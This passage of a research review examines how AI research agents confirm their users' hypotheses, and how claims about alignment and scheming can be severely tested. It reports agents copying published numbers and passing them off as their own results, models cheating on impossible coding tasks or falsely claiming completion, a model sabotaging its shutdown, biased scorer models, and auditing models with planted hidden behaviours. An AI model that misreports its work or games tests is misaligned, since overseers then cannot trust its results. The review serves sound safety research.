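The paper reports that the instruction lowered Claude Code's accuracy on impossible tasks from 100% to 70%, but the 100% is from runs without the published paper. With the published paper and no instruction, Claude Code scored 63%, so the visible harm came from seeing the published results, not from the instruction. For Codex, the paper uses the baseline with the published paper, and the instruction did lower accuracy, from 90% to 60%. Each percentage is based on 30 answers.

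When the agents got these tasks wrong, they often copied numbers from the published paper and presented them as their own results. This is a literal case of Mayo's "bad evidence, no test", because the agent reports a confirmation without having run anything, rather than just interpreting results favourably.

The instruction also helped by reducing the share of runs in which Codex gave up without an answer, from 12% with the paper alone to 0.5%. Having a target makes an agent more persistent, which is useful when a software package is missing but harmful when the data don't exist.

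An audit that traces each number to its source would catch the copying. Fixing the analysis in advance would not help, because it was already fixed. Replay wouldn't catch the copying either, since the agent could copy the same number every time.

### Wording

A report can also state the right conclusion in a misleading way. Balani and Panda score wrong claims about the data, which they call factual shifts, separately from a tone that is more positive or negative than the data justify.

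The researchers wrote four summaries of results, with statistics comparing prompted and unprompted versions of a language model on four kinds of conflict question. Of these studies, this one used the material closest to a safety experiment. The first summary contained a real effect. In the second, a difference between the versions disappeared after adjusting for reply length. The third showed no effect in a large sample, and the fourth showed no clear effect in a sample too small to settle the matter. A model received one of these summaries with one of four requests: a neutral one, one that asked for honesty, one that asked only for weaknesses, and one that asked for the most persuasive positive case. Each combination ran 30 times, and another model scored all 480 reports.

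With the neutral request, at most 3% of the reports on any summary were wrong and at most 7% had a slanted tone. The two one-sided requests did much more:

| Data | Only weaknesses: wrong claim | Only weaknesses: slanted tone | Positive case: wrong claim | Positive case: slanted tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 97% | 100% | 3% | 47% |
| Difference due to reply length | 0% | 83% | 0% | 13% |
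| No effect, large sample | 7% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| No clear effect, small sample | 70% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

When asked for a positive case from the small sample, the model did very badly because it usually called the result a credible null, which the sample was too small to show. It did not invent an effect to please the user. Only 5 of the 480 reports made a result sound better than the data allowed. The scoring model judged this separately from tone, so the slanted tone in the "positive case" column can't mostly have been optimism. The study therefore gives little sign that a model will report a false effect because its user wants one, at least when it has the statistics in front of it.

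The opposite error was much more common. When the model was told to look only for weaknesses, it explained away a real effect in 29 of 30 reports (97%). It cited the sample size, the suspiciously similar effects across the four kinds of question, and the use of the same model as judge. A careful reviewer might raise those points, and the request had forbidden any positive interpretation, so some of these reports may be fairer than the score suggests. All 30 reports were also about the same summary, so the 97% rate applies only to that example.

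Even so, the result is a warning for anyone who builds an assistant to refute hypotheses. Telling an agent to "report only weaknesses" decides the conclusion beforehand, just as "show that our method works" does. An instruction to "search for evidence against your hypothesis" still allows the agent to find none, and it helped most of the models that Xiao and Yu tried it on. A request for a completely honest assessment produced no wrong claims on three of the four summaries and a 13% rate of wrong claims on the fourth, the small sample.

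The other remedies do little about tone. A decision rule determines whether the report says "supported", but the assistant can still dwell on hopeful trends at length afterwards. A team could have code write the sentence that states the result, with the estimate and its interval, and let the assistant write only the text around it.

### An equivalent test for a safety experiment

Nearly all of this evidence comes from social science. Even the summaries in Balani and Panda's study were finished results, so no agent chose a prompt or ran a model. An assistant that decides which prompts to test in a safety project is searching for evidence and shaping the estimate at the same time. The finding that agents' estimates stay stable under pressure may not apply to such projects, because Asher and colleagues saw the most inflation where the agents had the most choices.

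A fair comparison would use a planted-answer test, in which the testers build the true answer into a research task and the assistant does not know it. For example, the assistant could test the claim that a training method reduces deception.

1. The testers train 20 small models with a method that makes answers vaguer but no more honest, and 20 with a method that really halves the rate of lies. They train another 20 on neutral conversations for comparison. They store all 60, so that no agent has to train anything.
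2. They measure the true rates of lying and vagueness on thousands of prompts that no agent sees.
3. Each agent investigates one of the two methods. It receives, at random, a neutral question, the same question with the user's belief that the method works, or an instruction to find support.
4. The agent chooses its own prompts, scoring model and analysis, then writes a one-page report. The testers keep the full log.

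The method that works is there to catch the opposite fault, since an agent that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The testers would then compare the three requests at each stage:

| Stage | What to measure | Remedy to try if the request changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The share of test prompts that could reveal vagueness, such as plain questions | An instruction or training to seek refutation |
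| Estimates | The average of all the agent's estimates, compared with the true reduction | An analysis fixed in advance |
| Choice of estimate | The reported estimate, compared with that average | Replay, or one retest on new prompts |
| Conclusion | Whether a rule the testers wrote beforehand gives the same verdict from the agent's numbers | A decision rule that code applies |
| Wording | How large a reduction readers infer from the text alone, compared with readers who see the numbers | A result sentence that code writes |

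The logs are essential for finding where confirmation entered. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that an agent that really produced a number and one that only wrote plausible code can leave the same final files.

The test would also need more runs than Alizadeh and colleagues used. Detecting a rise in unjustified support from 10% to 30% with 80% power takes about 60 runs per condition, while 20 runs would detect it only about a third of the time. Two methods and three requests make six conditions, so each agent would need 360 runs. If a run took two hours at the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, each agent's runs would cost about $2,900, plus the cost of training the 60 models.

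## Whether an assistant should oppose the hypothesis or not be told it

Some agents in that planted-answer test would receive only a neutral question. Asking neutrally may be a remedy, because an assistant that doesn't know what its user expects can't lean towards it. Another remedy is to build an assistant that seeks refutation, but it has to know the hypothesis to attack it. Researchers therefore have to choose between an assistant that argues against them and one whose evidence doesn't depend on what they think.

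Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, offer a measure that separates the two. They put a set of yes-or-no questions to a model twice, once with a hint that the user thinks the answer is yes and once with a hint that it is no. The score is

$$S=\log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{hint of yes})}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{hint of no})}$$

A model scores above zero if it follows the user's view, below zero if it opposes whatever the user suggests, and zero if the user's view makes no difference.

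### Certainty without progress

In February, Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argued that an assistant can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly, without telling a single lie. It only has to choose its examples to suit the user's hypothesis. The proof goes as follows:

1. A person sees some data *d*₀ and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability, *p*(*h*|*d*₀).
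2. The person tells the assistant one hypothesis, *h*\*, naming each hypothesis as often as its probability warrants.
3. The assistant replies with an example *d*₁ that is typical of *h*\*, whether or not it is typical of the world.
4. The person mistakes the example for independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule.
5. Now average over every hypothesis the person might have named and every example that might have followed. The probability of seeing *d*₁ is the same sum that appears in the denominator of Bayes' rule, so the two cancel:

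$$\sum_{d_1}\frac{p(d_1\mid h)\,p(h\mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'}p(d_1\mid h')\,p(h'\mid d_0)}\;\sum_{h^*}p(d_1\mid h^*)\,p(h^*\mid d_0)=p(h\mid d_0)$$

The average belief after the conversation equals the average belief before it, and the same holds after any number of rounds.

Suppose 100 people have seen the numbers 2, 4, 6. Each gives a probability of 80% to "even numbers that go up by two" and 20% to "any even numbers", which is the true rule. Suppose also that one in ten sets of even numbers goes up by two. Eighty people guess the first rule, and the assistant shows each of them a set that goes up by two. The other 20 guess the second rule, and two of them happen to see such a set as well. These 82 people now give the false rule a probability of 98%, while the other 18 have ruled it out. The average probability is still 80%, but most people are nearly certain of the false rule. If the assistant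 had ignored their guesses and drawn its sets at random from those that fit the true rule, 90 of the 100 people would have seen a set that breaks the false rule.

Step 2 is the least realistic part, because people usually name the hypothesis they think most likely. In the example, all 100 would then name the false rule and end up at 98%, so the average would move away from the truth. The proof also requires a user who doesn't suspect the assistant, since someone who knew how it chose its examples would learn nothing from them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) assumes a similarly trusting user, but its chatbot will also present false statements if they support the user's view.

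### A trial with five chatbots

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of Wason's number task in which the hidden rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, typed their guess at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Everyone started with 2, 4, 6, and a chatbot running GPT-5.1, rather than the participants, supplied the other two sets.

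| Chatbot | What it showed someone who guessed "goes up by two" | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Even numbers from a list fixed beforehand | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | Even numbers that break the guess, such as 2, 8, 14 | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Confirming | Even numbers that fit the guess, such as 8, 10, 12 | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | Whatever it chose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

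A fifth chatbot was instructed to make people feel intelligent and correct, but not told which numbers to show. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the default chatbot. The harm therefore seems to come more from the choice of examples than from the praise.

Among people who never found the rule, confirming examples raised confidence by 10.5 points and disconfirming ones lowered it by 15.8. The default chatbot raised confidence about as much as the one instructed to confirm.

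Whether opposition helps people find the truth is much less certain. People found it 8.4% of the time with confirming examples and 14.1% with disconfirming ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.143). The default chatbot did worse than the disconfirming one on a one-sided test (p = 0.043), but the 95% interval for that difference just includes zero. Random examples beat the default by 23.6 points, far more than chance would explain, although the team had not planned this comparison. By a rough calculation from the published rates, random examples also beat disconfirming ones by 4 to 27 points.

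In the random group, 16.1% of people left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. People whose guesses kept failing may have given up, so the two groups' confidence figures aren't fully comparable. Drop-out matters less for the discovery result, because about 25% of the random group would still have found the rule even if everyone who left had failed.

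### Why independence won, and whether it would in research

The likely reason is that an opponent also chooses its examples based on the guess. The set 2, 8, 14 refutes "goes up by two", but its numbers still go up in equal steps, so someone who sees it can switch to "goes up by the same amount each time" and be wrong again. Three different numbers in random order go up only one time in six, so random sets tend to eliminate several wrong rules at once, including some that the person hasn't thought of yet.

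But the people who wrote the random chatbot's list knew the rule and made every set fit it. No research assistant has that advantage. The nearest equivalent in a safety experiment is a prompt drawn at random from ordinary use, where serious lies are rare. If a model lies on one ordinary prompt in 1,000, only about a third of experiments with 400 such prompts would contain even one lie, so a researcher has to choose prompts with lying in mind.

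People in the trial also had to take whatever examples the chatbot gave them, whereas refutation prompts such as Dual-Goal help a model choose its own tests. The trial is therefore weak evidence against those prompts, but better evidence about what an assistant should show its user. The researcher can define a broad pool of prompts, including both plain questions and invitations to lie, and have code sample from it without regard to the result they hope for.

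### Expectations that the model brings with it

An assistant that isn't told the user's hypothesis still has one of its own, because its training data usually covered the subject. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, from October 2026, tests how far models rely on such knowledge instead of the data. It uses 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells, and the data files behind each question were edited in three ways. One version shuffled the data without changing the evidence, another removed the evidence for the correct answer, and a third reversed it so that the data supported a different option. A statistic chosen beforehand confirmed that every edit had the intended effect.

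Agents running on three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the data pointed to a different option, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%. In one run, the agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the files and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

Under the study's main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, an agent passes a question only if it answers correctly with the original data, changes its answer or reports a problem when the evidence is removed, and follows the evidence when it is reversed. The Claude agents scored 41%.

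The agents may not have ignored the data in the other 59% of cases. With a closed list of options, an agent can reach the right answer by ruling out the others, even after the direct evidence is gone. A scientist might also distrust data that contradict textbook biology. But in most runs that kept the old answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict, and agents followed a reversal only slightly more often when it was biologically ordinary, in 67% of runs.

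On the ten questions about genes, the team then replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. The agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while their accuracy with data hardly changed. The share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. Evidently the agents could already analyse the data, but the names had interfered. Codes also remove other clues that a name carries, so prior knowledge may not fully explain the results.

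*Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) had used the same technique in April to rank possible targets for cancer drugs. With gene names visible, Claude ranked the well-known cancer gene KRAS first for colorectal cancer and cited existing drugs, which were not in the data. With codes in place of the names, it ranked KRAS fifth. Across four cancers, hiding the names changed 16% of the top 20 choices, and both versions found the same number of approved drug targets. Cuccarese ran each version once per cancer, so some of the 16% may be variation between runs.

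Neutral names may not be enough when the data look familiar. Chauhan designed the synthetic universes in pairs, one with a textbook law and one with a slightly altered version, and gave the variables neutral names in both. The agent recovered the true law in five of 20 graded trials in altered universes. It succeeded in four of five trials with altered gravity, one of five with altered air resistance, and none of five with an altered spring. Only two trials in textbook universes had finished, and both succeeded, but two is far too few to tell whether familiarity caused the failures or the altered laws were harder to find.

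The air-resistance trials also show why a wrong belief can go unnoticed. All five reported laws predicted new data well, although four were wrong.

### How to blind a safety experiment

Blinding means keeping from people, or here from models, any information that could bias their part of the work. Cuccarese's rule of thumb is to blind a model wherever one would blind a human analyst doing the same job. For the claim that a training method reduces deception, the researcher could split the work among separate agents:

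| Role | What it receives | What it doesn't receive |
|---|---|---|
| Test designer | The definition of deception and the rival explanations, in random order | Which explanation the researcher favours |
| Scorer | One prompt, one reply, the scoring rules and the facts needed to check the reply | The model's label, the hypothesis, earlier scores and what the result will decide |
| Analyst | Scores for "model K" and "model R" | Which model had the training |
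| Writer | The planned measures | Any results |

A short program assigns the labels K and R at random, and a colleague keeps the key. The agents should not see the training method's name either, since they may have been trained on papers that praise it.

The scorer's part has the most evidence behind it. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge 1,520 replies as safe or unsafe, and varied one sentence about the verdicts' consequences. When they told DeepSeek-R1, one of the three, that high scores would put the tested model in front of millions of users, it marked 23.3% of the subtly harmful replies unsafe, down from 33.1%. That was the largest shift, and many were only a few percentage points. None of DeepSeek-R1's 4,560 written chains of reasoning mentioned the consequences, so a researcher reading them would not have noticed the bias.

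Labels also affect how models rate work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. Calling a set "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its ratings by about 0.3 to 0.6 points, regardless of who had actually chosen it. A scoring model should therefore not be told that a copy of itself trained the model under test.

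Telling a scorer to ignore such information is a poor substitute for hiding it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), seven of eight models rated an answer lower when a note called it a revision and reported a low earlier score. The team tested a warning to disregard the note in one case, and it did not reduce the effect.

Sharing the expected answer is just as risky. When *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* gave scoring models the original answer key, a run that followed the reversed data outscored one that ignored it only about 12% of the time. Scoring models have been blinded before, in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), where they didn't know which system had produced an answer and could add scores to the record but not change them.

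The writer drafts a conclusion for every outcome before the scores exist. For example:

- If one model lies less and answers plain questions as directly as the other, it is more honest.
- If one model lies less but also answers plain questions less directly, it may only be vaguer.
- If neither model clearly lies less, the experiment found no difference.

None of these sentences mentions training, so the agent has to accept the same evidence whichever model does better. Code then selects the sentence that fits the numbers and fills in the names. Nobody seems to have tested this step on research reports, but Bhalla and Gligorić tried something similar on debate questions. They had six models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and the score *S* fell close to zero for most of them.

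### Leaks and other limits of blinding

Blinding fails if an agent can work out what was hidden from it. While developing the reversed-evidence test, the team found that one agent had noticed an edit because of a file name stored inside a compressed file. In a safety experiment, file dates, training settings or the style of the replies could reveal which model is which. To check, the researcher can ask 20 fresh agents which model had the training, reassigning the labels at random for each. If the agents are only guessing, there is about a 2% chance that 15 or more will be right.

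Blinding also does not correct for a scorer that is less accurate on one model's replies, such as one that misses vague lies more often than plain ones. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example in which a scorer recognises 90% of the old version's good replies but 87% of the new version's, which makes a real gain of 2 percentage points look like a loss of 0.25. People therefore still have to label some replies from both models.

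Hiding the direction of the hypothesis doesn't stop an agent from looking for any significant difference, as the agents in the study by Gunsilius and colleagues appeared to do, so the researcher still needs a plan that fixes the analysis. An agent that invents the training method can't be blinded, because it knows what it is trying to improve.

### What an uninformed assistant loses

An assistant that doesn't know the purpose of an experiment may design a worse one. Suppose the training method is meant to reduce lies told under pressure. An assistant that knows this can use all 400 prompts to test for them. One that knows only that two models may differ in honesty might spread the prompts over ten kinds of lie, leaving 40 for lies told under pressure. With 40 prompts instead of 400, the chance of detecting a drop in those lies from 30% to 22% at the usual 5% level falls from about 83% to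 about 20%. Xiao and Yu's agents likewise did better when the user suggested the right answer.

Cuccarese accepts that blinding is counterproductive in tasks meant to draw on a model's knowledge, such as reviewing literature or proposing hypotheses. A scorer can also have too little information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares judges given only an answer with judges also given the answer's constraints, such as the source it should agree with. A scorer can't recognise a lie without information about what the model believed, so withholding that information to keep the scorer neutral would make the scores useless.

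Researchers can avoid most of this loss by telling the agent that designs the test every rival explanation, but not which one they favour. The agent then knows that its prompts have to distinguish honesty from vagueness, and it can design plain questions to do that. It may still guess the favourite, since researchers rarely train a model to make it vaguer. But a guess will probably influence it less than a request to "show that our training method reduces deception".

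### Objecting without reason

An assistant told to object can raise objections even when nothing is wrong. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that language models reviewing chip designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. In *Beyond Consensus* (2026), giving a scoring model a "strict" role lowered its scores by about 0.75 and 0.61 points on two tasks but did not clearly change how it ranked the work.

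Such objections can do damage if another agent acts on them. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a reviewer that rejected a correct answer of 17 to a geometry problem, citing a theorem about circles that didn't apply. The agent that had solved the problem accepted the objection and changed its answer to 7. This case was selected as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

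Training can also make a model too sceptical. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), older models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27% to 47% of valid corrections. Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling a model not to be sycophantic could make it more so. Having the model consider the opposite suggestion worked better, but it overcorrected Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned slightly against its user. The model's average score fell from about −0.06 to −0.23. A score of −0.23 means it said "yes" roughly 1.7 times as often after a hint of "no" as after a hint of "yes".

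Some AI critics raise few clearly false objections. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) gave AI reviewers papers without planted errors and checked the problems they raised. For all but two systems, fewer than 9% of the objections to astrophysics papers were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, the field closest to safety research.

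Letting the model reason before it answers may partly solve the problem. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a short reply limit cut off a model's reasoning, giving in to a user and correcting a real mistake behaved like one tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one suppressed the other. When the model had room to reason, the two behaved like separate tendencies, and self-correction was the larger effect. *RTLReviewBench* similarly got its largest improvement by asking for the reasoning before the verdict.

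Reflexive objection is as uninformative as reflexive agreement because both occur largely regardless of whether the claim is true. Suppose a critic objects to 90% of false claims and 60% of true ones. If half of all claims are false, an objection raises the probability that a claim is false only from 50% to 60%. An objection is more useful when it comes with a test that could prove it wrong. "The model may only be vaguer" can be tested by asking the model plain questions, but "the sample may not be representative" can't be tested until the critic names the missing prompts.

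A study can therefore use both blinding and opposition, at different stages. Agents that have not been told the hypothesis first collect and score the evidence. A critic that knows the hypothesis then proposes further tests, and the blinded scorer grades the replies to those tests too, without knowing whether the critic or the researcher requested them.

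## Whether claims about alignment can be severely tested

A blinded study that withstands an informed critic's objections might establish that a training method reduces lying on certain prompts. Before releasing a model, a developer has to answer the much bigger question of whether the model is safe. This takes an overall safety assessment, which is a judgement of how likely an AI system is to be safe, based on many pieces of evidence. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that AI agents could produce a convincing assessment that is catastrophically wrong, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work.

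### The sceptical case

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a popular plan for aligning AI that is far more capable than people. In this plan, today's agents and human researchers study how to align the next generation of agents and estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. If the probability is low enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help to assess their own successors. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that the assessment could contain errors that nobody notices. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail: the first agents may already be scheming, or nobody may find a way to align the next ones.

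The first difficulty is that researchers rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models. Someone has to judge how much the results reveal about the model the claim is about.

That judgement is what Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task, one without clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard because human judgement of the answer is systematically flawed. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists could be wrong for decades without serious harm, but an over-optimistic safety assessment leads straight to deployment, and the first sign of the error could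 be a disaster.

Human researchers make errors of judgement too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect agents' errors to be harder to find:

- **Training for approval.** Human feedback rewards work that convinces reviewers. The mistakes that reviewers notice become rarer, and the ones they miss remain.
- **Unfamiliar mistakes.** An agent might call a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Few human researchers would do that, so few reviewers would look for it.
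- **Shared origins.** Copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers that training sets) and learned from the same data, so they tend to make the same mistakes.
- **Volume.** Agents produce more research than people can review carefully.
- **Arguments that people can't follow.** Aligning a very capable system may require concepts that no human reviewer understands.

Training for approval is the closest of these to an assistant confirming its user's hypothesis. If reviewers hope that the next model is safe, agents trained on their feedback learn to write assessments that reach this conclusion and have no visible faults.

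There is little evidence that agents' errors are harder to spot than those of human researchers. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. These figures show that models misreport their work, but people caught them. Neither figure compares agents with human researchers, who also write to please reviewers.

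### When ten passes are worth two

The argument about combining evidence is much stronger, because it applies even if every study is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten can be wrong.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each test misses a scheming agent 30% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that a scheming agent passes *n* of them is 0.3 to the power *n*. Now suppose instead that there is a chance *c* that an assumption behind all the tests is wrong, in which case every test misses, and that each test otherwise misses independently with probability *m*. Then

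$$P(\text{passes all } n\mid\text{scheming})=c+(1-c)\,m^{n}$$

If *c* is 10% and *m* is about 22%, a single test still misses 30% of the time, so each test looks as good as before.

| Tests passed | Chance that a scheming agent passes, independent tests | Chance with one shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10% |

After ten passes, the severity of "this agent is not scheming" is 0.999994 if the tests are independent and 0.90 if they share the assumption. Two independent tests would give 0.91, so the ten related tests are slightly less severe than two independent ones. If the shared assumption accounts for every miss, the ten tests are only as severe as one. Suppose also that the prior probability of scheming is 20% and that a safe agent always passes. After ten passes, the chance that the agent is scheming is then about one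 in 680,000 if the tests are independent, and one in 41 if they share the assumption.

More tests of the same kind would hardly change the 10%, but a single test that doesn't rely on the assumption would cut it to 3%, even with the same 30% miss rate.

Checks on individual studies can't fix this. All ten papers could follow their preregistered plans and pass an audit of their logs, because no agent chose the assumption during the run, so no log shows it as a choice. A reviewer could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice. Engineers who assess other dangerous systems draw networks of which pieces of evidence depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but a network can include only the dependencies that somebody has noticed. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own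 training, every paper that had ruled this out fails at once.

### Why they want agents trained for judgement

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers have to train agents to do these hard-to-supervise tasks reliably the first time. Corrections after deployment could come too late, and training on human approval only teaches agents to convince people.

One approach is to train agents on an easier task and rely on the skill carrying over to a harder one. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that this helps it design better ones. But the quality of the existing tests limits the training, and nobody can measure whether the skill carried over without a way to score the harder task.

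The other approach is scalable oversight, a group of methods for supervising work that people can't judge directly. In a debate, for instance, two agents argue about a conclusion until a person has to judge only one disputed step. Some of these steps will still be hard to judge. Most of these methods also assume that the parts of an argument combine simply, like the steps of a proof, but correlated probabilities don't combine that way.

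The case for better judgement is convincing, but a developer who can't tell whether an assessment is right also can't tell whether training has made assessments better. Checking either requires practice tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and completed research projects that the agent hasn't seen.

### The same charge against human researchers

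Human safety researchers have faced similar criticism. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), also from the AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Her trainers raised her like a child, wanted her to succeed, and wrote down the signs that impressed them most. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that they had been prompting him without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs of repeated demands for an orange.

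Summerfield and colleagues find four of the same weaknesses in scheming research: reliance on anecdotes, missing hypotheses and controls, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerated interpretation. The best-known anecdote they discuss comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The model reportedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind to get the worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't browse.

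Missing controls are a more serious problem. In one study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did. This could simply show that models follow instructions. For experiments in which a model faces shutdown, Summerfield and colleagues propose a control that poses the same kind of conflict in a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then informed that another is better, may waver between them. If it wavers as often as a model facing shutdown, the shutdown experiment was not a severe test of self-preservation.

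They also point out that most of these papers come from a small, close-knit group who already expect very powerful AI soon, which creates pressure to find danger.

A researcher who worked on several of the criticised studies agreed that any claim about how often models are inclined to misbehave needs controls, but added that some experiments look only for exceptions to a rule, such as "this model always follows its guidelines". This defence is fair, because one genuine exception refutes the rule however contrived the situation. But an exception does not show how common the behaviour is, which is what readers of such papers usually want to know. The same researcher defended words like "deceive" as the clearest description of what the models do, while Summerfield and colleagues would reserve them for cases where an experiment has shown that the model had the truth available.

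Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that catastrophic risks justify a lower standard of evidence. They answer that letting the stakes influence the assessment leads to groupthink. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the more useful point that weak evidence can justify precautions as long as researchers describe it as weak.

Gupta and colleagues also tested controls for studies of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. Scoring the same answers with different scoring models and cut-offs gave rates of misbehaviour from 3.7% to 12.9%. They then trained a small model on harmless but odd data. Text expressing unpopular aesthetic tastes produced a rate of 5.9%, and text on scatological themes 4.5%. A rate of 5% after training on harmful examples would therefore be poor evidence that the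 harmful content caused the misbehaviour. In another case they describe, a model had sabotaged its own shutdown, and researchers later traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

These examples count against the most pessimistic version of the sceptics' argument. Researchers misjudged some results, but other researchers exposed the errors by naming a rival explanation and testing it, which they could do because the models were weak enough to retest safely. The criticism has also had some effect. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which looks for real-world incidents, concedes that earlier experiments tended to produce anecdotes instead of testing hypotheses, though it maintains that the experiments point to concerning behaviour.

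### Models with planted flaws

Planted-answer tests can measure how often an investigation finds a problem that exists. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include agreeing with users even when they are wrong, and giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it.

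An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any of the ten was right. The team repeated this 16 times for every model and set of tools.

| What the agent could use | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that writes varied text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
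| Conversation, plus a helper that gets the model to write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a helper that writes the start of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus summaries of an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus an intervention meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

At these rates, if a developer follows up all ten guesses and none is right, the claim that the model has none of these behaviours has a severity of about 0.58 with the best tools. For the models that were hardest to audit, the average across tools was 0.22. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small, older model, and a stronger agent would probably do better. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves. Every model in the benchmark has a planted flaw, so the results don't measure how often the agent would report a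 flaw in a model that has none.

Repeating the audit helps less than you would expect from its average success rate. If every model had a 35.5% chance of being exposed in each run, three runs would expose 73% of them. But when the agent used only conversation, it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and deference to users in only 17. Further runs mostly find the easy behaviours again, which is a measurable example of the problem of correlated tests.

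Some agents failed to identify a model's behaviour even though they had evidence of it. One model secretly wrote the expected answers to coding tests into its programs. A tool that reads a model's internal signals picked up features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the planted behaviour was to grow increasingly enthusiastic during conversations. The audit summaries described this, but agents reported sycophancy.

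The summaries also narrowed the search. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often, and half of these runs used the questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. These agents found the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents without the summaries. Researchers can see this kind of failure when they have planted the answer, but in a real audit the same agents would have submitted a plausible report.

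### Targets that a computer can score

Agents do much better when they have a score to improve. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The score is the performance gap recovered:

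$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{trained model's score}-\text{weak model's score}}{\text{score with correct labels}-\text{weak model's score}}$$

The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000.

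The agents had found their methods using judgements of chat replies. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best made performance on coding worse. The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, but the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 seems not to have been tested at that scale.

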